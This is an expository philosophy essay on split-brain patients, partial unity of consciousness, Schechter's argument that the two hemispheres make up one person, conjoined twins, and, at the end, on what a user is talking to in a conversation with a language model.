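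Many philosophers think the model makes no sense. Some complain that we cannot imagine what it would be like to have such a consciousness, but Bayne dismisses this because we cannot imagine being a bat either. His own objection is that we find it very hard even to suppose that there is something it is like to be partially unified, though we easily suppose this of being a bat. If "key" is experienced with the bell, and the bell with "ring", it seems that one subject must experience all three. Bayne accepts that this intuition will not convince everyone. Even Lockwood admits he has doubts about whether the model is coherent.

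The intuition may come from looking for a single point of view that takes in the whole arrangement. If the model is true, the patient never has an overall experience that includes both words, so we should not expect to find one by trying to imagine it.

### Why the patient's own view cannot settle it

Hurley compares partial unity with the possibility that the patient has two experiences of the bell:

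| | How the experiences are connected |
|---|---|
| Partial unity | "key" — bell — "ring" |
| Duplication | "key" — first bell, and separately, second bell — "ring" |

The patient could not tell from his experience whether there is one experience of the bell or two. Either way, there is an experience of "key" with a bell and an experience of "ring" with a bell, and no experience contains both words. If there were two experiences of the bell, he could not compare them, because they would not occur together.

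Hurley denies that a patient could settle the matter by reporting that he feels like one person. Her reason is the "just more content" argument, which starts from Bernard Williams's discussion of Descartes. Descartes began with "I think", and Lichtenberg objected that he was entitled only to "there is thinking going on". Williams replied that Lichtenberg's wording doesn't distinguish thoughts that belong to one person from thoughts that belong to different people. Suppose there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that it is cold. If one person has both, there may also be a thought that it is raining and cold, but there need not be if two people have one each.

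Hurley concludes that something other than the contents of consciousness must settle whether two experiences belong together. The thought "these experiences are all mine" does not settle it, because two separate streams, one with "key" and one with "ring", could each contain that thought. Adding the thinker's name would not help, because two people could each believe that she was the only Susan Hurley.

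Hurley thinks we would still need a general rule even if we could check for an experience of both words. Checking may tell us whether certain kinds of experience occur together, but not whether the experience of the bell that accompanies "key" is the very same one that accompanies "ring". To settle that, we need something objective, such as facts about a person, a body or a brain. The only alternative she sees is that there is sometimes no fact about how many experiences there are. She does not argue against this, but thinks it would be hard to accept for anyone who believes that consciousness can be understood entirely from within.

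On Schechter's account, R and L are a case of this kind, since each identifies with the whole patient. The argument does not establish which objective facts matter. Schechter would look at how directly mental states interact, while Hurley would look at what the connections do, even if they run outside the brain.

### Marcel's doubts about the evidence

In Sergent's experiments, patients could say which of two digits was higher but not whether the two were the same. Hurley used these results to illustrate how consciousness might be partially unified. Marcel (1994), a psychologist, replied in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* that they might have nothing to do with consciousness.

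Psychologists usually treat an answer as a report of conscious experience if the person gives it willingly, and as a sign of unconscious processing if she says she saw nothing and has to guess. Hurley noted that Sergent's patients answered easily, without being prompted to guess. But experimenters had been testing them for 24 to 26 years. Marcel compared them with GY, who has blindsight: he can respond to things in a part of his visual field where he reports seeing nothing. After 12 years of tests, GY guessed without being asked to and without protest. Two of Sergent's patients also could not point to or draw the digit on the left, and the third needed two to five seconds to do so, whereas all the answers in the experiment came within two seconds. Sergent told Marcel that she doubted the patients were conscious of both sides at once.

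Another problem is that the patients judged which digit was higher in one session and whether the digits matched in another, so the results do not show unity and disunity at the same moment. Hurley answered that facts about consciousness can hold at the same time even if we observe them at different times. She also stressed that her argument concerned an imaginary patient who was conscious of the relevant information. Marcel's doubts therefore leave the "just more content" argument intact, but they remove much of the reason to think Sergent's patients were examples of partial unity.

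Marcel thought that his own experiments with ten people who had intact brains were more relevant. A faint light either came on or did not, and each person indicated "yes" by blinking, pressing a button and speaking, all on the same trial. In some blocks of trials they reported whether they had been aware of the light, and in others they guessed whether it had come on. These are the results from the later reporting blocks and the guessing blocks:

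| Response | Reported a light that came on | Reported a light that did not | Guessed correctly that a light came on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | 77.5% | 30% | 87.5% |
| Button | 67.5% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| Speech | 57.5% | 40% | 80% |

How people responded made little difference when they guessed but a large difference when they reported whether they had seen the light. On some trials, a person reported with a finger that she had seen the light and said aloud that she had not. People did not notice the contradiction unless they could take their time responding. Marcel suggested that one experience of the light might be available to the part of consciousness that controls a button but not to the part that controls speech.

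If Marcel is right, even an ordinary person may briefly lack a single point of view on whether she saw a light. A more cautious explanation is that people sometimes make mistakes when they respond quickly, perhaps more often in speech than in blinking. But that would not explain why speech did almost as well as blinking when people guessed, so we should take Marcel's results seriously. Still, they concern a barely visible light and a fraction of a second, and nobody would count two agents because of them.

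### One body and the sense of being one

Most people feel that they are one, and so do split-brain patients. In *Singularity and consciousness*, de Haan, Scholte and colleagues (2021) distinguish this feeling from how many subjects there are. They propose that perception, memory, language and attention produce many experiences in parallel, often without integrating them. On their view, the sense of being one arises when someone has to act with a single body in surroundings that allow only some actions. She can see many things at once, but she can't walk in two directions or say two sentences at once. They suggest that the limit on speech is why thinking in words seems to come from a single thinker.

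Their evidence comes partly from people with other kinds of brain damage. Some patients deny one impairment but readily acknowledge others. One had several problems but denied only her difficulty in recognising faces. Such patients lose awareness of something specific and still feel that they are one. People with depersonalisation disorder or under some drugs may lose much of their sense of self while continuing to perceive. These cases are good evidence that the feeling of being one depends on something other than how well a person's experiences fit together, but weaker evidence that it depends on the demands of action.

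De Haan and colleagues expected the feeling of being one to rely on parts of the brain involved in planning, including structures below the cortex that surgery leaves connected. They scanned the split-brain patient DDC at rest and found seven networks that resembled those of people with intact brains, five of which were largely symmetrical across the hemispheres. But on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the overlap with the normal networks was only 0.10 to 0.22. DDC was also only one patient, and he may have kept a little of the anterior commissure. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that a complete cut severely disrupted coordination between the hemispheres. The scan does not show that any coordination between DDC's hemispheres gave him a sense of being one.

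The proposal does not depend on this scan, and it helps to explain the split-brain case. R and L share a body, so each faces the same limits on what that body can do, and each could therefore develop a sense of being the only one there. Two riders on a tandem must also produce a single movement, but neither feels like the only one there, because each has a body that the other cannot feel. The need to produce a single response thus seems to create this sense only when the body also feels like one's own.

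### Integrated information theory and slow loops

De Haan and colleagues think that leading theories of consciousness say too little about the difference between being one subject and feeling like one. Their example is integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed. According to the theory, a system is conscious if it can be in a rich variety of states and its parts are strongly interconnected. If there is more integration within the parts than there is connection between them, the parts are conscious and the whole is not. We can write this roughly as:

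integration within each part > connection between the parts → one consciousness for each part

The theory therefore suggests that a split-brain patient has two conscious agents, one for each hemisphere, because his brain integrates most information within a hemisphere. De Haan and colleagues add that both could mistakenly believe they were a single agent.

The implication is clearer for parts that have no direct connection and influence each other only by a slow loop through the body or surroundings. Suppose Hurley's imaginary acallosal person passed information between her hemispheres only by turning her head. Within each hemisphere, many cells would influence each other during every turn. The loop would carry far less information, and more slowly. Unless the loop somehow connected the hemispheres more strongly than each was connected within itself, the theory would imply two consciousnesses,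 whether she turned her head automatically or on purpose.

Functionalists have reason to reject this verdict, since they hold that a connection matters for what it does. If the loop did everything for this person that a corpus callosum does for others, they would say she has one consciousness. Supporters of the theory can reply that systems with different internal structures may behave the same way, and that consciousness depends on the structure. Observing her behavior can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree about how she behaves.

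The theory also implies that if we gradually strengthened the connection between two hemispheres, a tiny increase would at some point replace two subjects with one, perhaps with no noticeable change in behaviour. Anyone who finds partial unity plausible will instead expect overlapping experiences at intermediate strengths. De Haan and colleagues have a different objection. They think patients respond in too unified a way for each hemisphere to be an independent agent. But real patients' hemispheres keep some direct connections, so this objection has less force against the theory's verdict on a person with only the loop.

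Rejecting Tononi's theory would not by itself show that the loop unites her experiences. De Haan and colleagues describe two rival theories. On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a network that receives it from many parts of the cortex and sends it out to many others. On recurrent processing theory, signals passing back and forth within a small region can produce experiences that a person cannot report. As de Haan and colleagues read them, both theories, like Tononi's, require massive and coherent brain activity for consciousness to be unified, and an occasional turn of the head would be unlikely to produce such activity.

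## Counting persons and moral subjects

A split-brain patient with two points of view could still be one person, depending on what a person is. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett separates a metaphysical notion, roughly an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent, from a moral notion, roughly an agent who is accountable and has both rights and responsibilities. He asks whether being a person in the metaphysical sense is enough to be one in the moral sense. Schechter's view requires more. She thinks that R and L each perceive, feel and decide, but that only the two together make up someone whom others can treat as a person.

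According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, worries about morality and law are among the reasons people resist finding more than one psychological being in a body. Moor, in *Split Brains and Atomic Persons*, finds the main arguments for two persons inadequate, and adds that theoretical and practical consequences weigh heavily in favour of one. If an operation for epilepsy left two people in one body, it would be awkward for them to share a marriage and debts. That is a reason to count carefully, but it isn't evidence of how many persons there are. If there were a second person, ignoring them would be much worse than dealing with these difficulties.

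### Schechter's argument for one person

Schechter's argument begins with self-consciousness. In everyday speech, the word describes an emotion. In WFIU's radio interview *Philosopher and Cognitive Scientist Elizabeth Schechter* (2020), she gives the example of someone who is walking down the street easily until she notices how she looks to others and suddenly feels that she has forgotten how to walk. Philosophers usually mean something more basic, the ability to recognise oneself as a being with thoughts, hopes and plans. Schechter thinks the emotion requires this ability.

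She also thinks that persons need the social side of it. When Schechter tries to imagine human life without common knowledge, she finds that she is picturing "rather clever cats" instead of people. Her argument comes to this:

1. A person must be able to think of herself as the object of other people's thoughts, as well as the thinker of her own.
2. To think of herself as the object of someone's thoughts, she must be able to tell herself apart from that thinker.
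3. R and L can each tell the whole patient apart from other people, but neither can tell itself apart from the other.
4. So R and L cannot deal with each other as distinct persons, and they deal with each other and with everyone else as parts of one person.
5. So R and L together make up one person.

Schechter does not argue that R or L is too simple to be a person. As she told WFIU, people who have lost a whole hemisphere, even the one that controlled their speech, still seem to feel embarrassed at appropriate moments. She could have concluded more quickly that R is not a person by arguing that its grammar is too poor for it to tell a story about itself, but she deliberately sets R's limited language aside. She admits that a critic might think she is ignoring too much. The advantage of her approach is that, unlike an argument from R's poor grammar, it does not cast doubt on whether people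 who lose their language after a stroke are persons.

The move from step 4 to step 5 needs support. Schechter told WashU that R and L are "one of us" because "they are not two of us". But things that are not two persons, such as a pair of gloves, need not make up one person. The support must come from the first half of step 3. The whole patient can tell himself from his neighbours, worry about what they think of him and apologise to them, whichever thinker is responsible for the apology. If these abilities are enough for being a person, the patient is a person.

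### Objections to the argument

Schechter's book examines objections to both halves of this reasoning, including what she calls the relational fact objection and the objection that her condition is too strict.

Schechter holds that R and L may each have what it takes to be a person and still not be distinct persons, because of how they relate to each other. Hemispherectomy raises an objection to this view. If surgeons removed a split-brain patient's left hemisphere, R would remain, with the same internal structure as before, and would be a person just as other people with one hemisphere are. Whether R is a person would then depend on whether L is there too, and it may seem that being a person should not depend on that. Schechter accepts the dependence. It is less strange than it sounds, because statehood can also depend on relations. Slovakia already had a population and a territory when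 it became a sovereign state in 1993, and it became one because its relation to the Czech lands changed.

Laitinen describes a "moral objection" to some theories on which people become full persons only when others recognise them. If such a theory were true, consistent racism or sexism would leave its victims less than full persons, and their moral status would depend on other people's attitudes. The objection does not apply to Schechter's argument, even though R and L do not recognise each other, because her condition concerns what they are able to do. A racist who refuses to recognise a woman does not take away her ability to tell herself from him. The objection would, however, apply to anyone who concluded that R matters less because L has never noticed it.

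Schechter's condition for being a person could be too strict in another way. It excludes infants, who cannot think of themselves as the objects of other people's judgements, yet most of us believe that infants matter a great deal. Schechter can reasonably reply that she is saying what persons are, not who matters. But then we cannot infer from her conclusion about persons how many beings in the patient's body have interests of their own.

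A further difficulty is that if a patient read Schechter's book and believed it, R and L could work out that there were two of them, and it would be odd if reading a book turned one person into two. Schechter can avoid this result because her condition concerns the immediate, bodily way of telling oneself from others, which R and L would still lack. But she expects that our impression of a single person would weaken if L began to describe R's actions as things "she" did and R could speak about L in the same way.

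Schechter's book also discusses whether a patient with two thinkers can govern himself, as we expect persons to do. Some patients in Japan with damage towards the front of the corpus callosum provide some help with this question. The doctor who described them called their problem "conflict of intentions". Schechter tells WFIU that one of these patients might be on his way upstairs for a book when he felt an intention to fetch something from downstairs, and he would stand on the staircase for 20 minutes because he could not see how to choose. Another might carry a watering can into the bathroom and then be unable to wash his face because he had only one hand free.

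Schechter suggests that each hemisphere had formed its own intention and that the damage kept the two intentions from being put in order. Even if she is right, few people would say that the patient on the staircase was two persons. So someone can be one person and still be very bad at settling his own conflicts. But these patients were aware of both intentions, while a split-brain patient reports only one. He cannot try to settle a conflict he doesn't know about, so he has to correct his actions after he sees them. That is a weak kind of self-government, and anyone who thinks persons need a stronger kind has reason to doubt that the split-brain patient is fully one person.

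### Whether suffering counts once or twice

Schechter believes that R and L are distinct subjects of experience. If she is right, one person can contain two sufferers. Suppose R sees something frightening and is afraid for ten minutes while L stays calm. R's fear is bad because of how it feels to R. Being unable to tell itself from L would not make R's fear any less bad, just as having no idea what others think of it does not make an infant's pain any less bad. The number of sufferers therefore depends on the number of subjects, which the argument for one person does not change.

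A doctor might have one dose of a painkiller and two patients with equally bad headaches, one of whom has a split brain. If R and L each have a headache, the dose would relieve two headaches in the split-brain patient and only one in the other, so other things being equal, the split-brain patient should get it. But it is hard to believe that an operation for epilepsy doubled the importance of his headaches.

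One explanation is that the patient's one face and one voice mislead us. Another, which defenders of partial unity could give, is that R and L may share a single headache. Godfrey-Smith notes in his review of Schechter's book that the evidence about shared moods also fits two separate feelings of the same kind, so we should not be confident about whether the patient's headache counts once or twice.

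Frustration is easier to divide between L and R. When the left hand pushes away the paper that L is trying to read, L may be annoyed with the hand. In an online exchange about such cases, Schechter grants that L's annoyance might make R annoyed too. But L would attribute its annoyance to what R had done, and R would not. If there are two subjects, they are upset about different things, and something that calmed one might not calm the other.

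Consent raises the same problem. Suppose a doctor asks the patient for permission to perform a painful procedure on his left hand, and he says yes. A person may sensibly accept pain now for the sake of later health, but may not accept it on behalf of another adult who could have been asked. On Schechter's view the patient is one person, and he has agreed. But L produced the answer, and R may feel more of the pain. The doctor could also ask R by flashing the question on the left of a screen and letting the left hand point to "yes" or "no". This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if we doubt that R is a separate subject. But if the two answers differed, the argument that the patient is one person would not help her decide which to follow.

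The hardest case is the removal of a hemisphere. If surgeons took out the patient's left hemisphere to stop dangerous seizures, the person would survive, since R would carry on his life. But L would not survive, and on Schechter's account L was a thinker with its own experiences and plans. Someone who believes that only the deaths of persons matter would regret only the patient's lost abilities, while someone who thinks that the end of any such subject matters would also regret the end of L, even though no relative would mourn it and R would not notice it.

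### The Hensel and Hogan twins

Conjoined twins test whether these criteria wrongly count two persons as one, because everyone agrees that each pair is two persons. Abigail and Brittany Hensel, born in Minnesota in 1990, have separate heads and brains but share most of a body below the neck. Each moves and feels the arm and leg on her own side, so they have to coordinate their movements to walk, swim and drive.

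The conjoined twins are a clear counterexample to counting persons by counting bodies. Like people in rocking chairs, they are two agents whose movements fit together automatically, since they surely do not deliberate about each step. Schechter's criteria fit them well, because each twin decides for herself, and one twin's decision affects the other's thoughts only through something the other can see, hear or feel.

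A shared body still ties conjoined twins' interests together. Schechter observes that if only one twin can move a limb, the limb is in a sense hers alone, but if it becomes badly infected, both twins will die. A surgeon who wanted to operate on that limb would need to ask both of them.

The Hensels also raise a problem for Schechter's claim that R and L cannot tell themselves apart because they share so much of a body. R mainly controls and feels the left hand and L the right. The Hensels' control and feeling are divided in a somewhat similar way, yet neither mistakes her sister's actions for her own. Sharing a trunk and legs cannot explain the difference, because the Hensels share them too. More likely, R and L cannot tell themselves apart because they share a face, a pair of eyes and a voice, and because they spent many years as parts of one mind before the operation. If the history matters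 most, people who had the operation in early childhood might be better at noticing the other thinker than people who had it as adults.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined at the head. Their brains connect at the thalamus, and some of what one twin senses may reach the other without passing through movement and perception. In the table, the column for R and L follows Schechter's account.

| | Hensel twins | Hogan twins | R and L |
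|---|---|---|---|
| Does each decide independently? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do their mental states interact directly? | Apparently not | Perhaps, in perception | To some extent, but mostly not |
| Can each tell herself, or itself, from the other? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many persons? | Two | Two | One |

Only the ability to tell oneself from the other varies with the number of persons, as Schechter's condition predicts. But this match does not independently support her condition, because we would put "one" in the last column only if we already accepted her argument or shared the intuition behind it. The twins do show, more modestly, that a direct connection between two brains need not make their owners one person.

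The evidence for that connection's effects is weaker than the anatomy might suggest. According to Schechter, the twins' parents learned that Tatiana disliked ketchup when they saw her trying to scrape it off her tongue while only Krista was eating it. This is a family's interpretation of a child's behaviour, and Tatiana might have reacted to the smell, since the girls' heads are joined and both can smell the same food. Schechter also mentions signs that Krista, with her eyes closed, can have a visual experience of something Tatiana is looking at, and calls this evidence suggestive.

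A controlled test would cover one twin's eyes and ask her to name pictures that only her sister could see. With four pictures in random order, the chance of naming ten in a row correctly by guessing would be:

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

The experimenters would have to stop the seeing twin from giving clues by whispering or by moving her head, which the other would feel. Success would then be good evidence that visual information crosses between their brains, but it would not show that they share an experience. Schechter points out that Krista might in some sense be using Tatiana's eyes, and so could see the picture whether or not Tatiana saw it. To test this, the experimenters could distract Tatiana until she missed a picture in front of her, and check whether Krista could still name it.

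Schechter thinks we don't need these results to know that the twins are distinct thinkers. She also prefers to say that they have two experiences of the same type rather than one shared experience, because the taste of ketchup affected each twin's psychology differently. That is a good reason to count two minds, but a weaker reason to count two experiences, since one experience could have different effects in two minds.

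In the ketchup story, Krista was eating the ketchup, presumably because she liked it, while Tatiana tried to get rid of it. Even if they shared a single taste, only Tatiana suffered from it. Counting sensations would therefore not tell us how much suffering there was, and we would have to ask which subjects minded. The same could be true of a headache that R and L shared.

### Conversations with language models

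David Chalmers asked in 2025 what a user is talking to in a conversation with a language model. Different machines may compute successive steps of the conversation, and the transcript links these steps because each one takes in the text so far. The other party might be the model, which can hold many conversations at once. It might also be a process on one machine, which may end after a single reply, or something that lasts as long as the conversation. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) adds that one name and one column of text can hide several models' outputs, stored memories and safety filters.

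Jonathan Birch doubts that there is a lasting conversation partner. According to *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), he emphasises that distinct models are used in different places, and he assumes that a character's mind, if it had one, would be inside the model. The paper rejects this assumption and argues that characters emerge from the interaction between the user and the model. It compares them with Dungeons & Dragons characters, who arise between two players and can seem to have continuous minds. The comparison shows that a character can last without any one machine or brain containing it. But nobody thinks a Dungeons & Dragons character feels pain when it loses a fight, so lasting in this way is not enough to make something a moral subject.

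Schechter's test does not settle the dispute. The steps influence each other through a written record, as ants do through a trail, but whether reading that record counts as perception depends on whether we take the thinker to be a single step or the whole conversation. The character's use of "I" does not settle it either. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* calls the mistake of inferring from a speaking role that there is a being with the states described "deictic laundering". A split-brain patient's use of "I" is similarly weak evidence of how many thinkers he contains, though in his case we have independent reasons to believe there is at least one.
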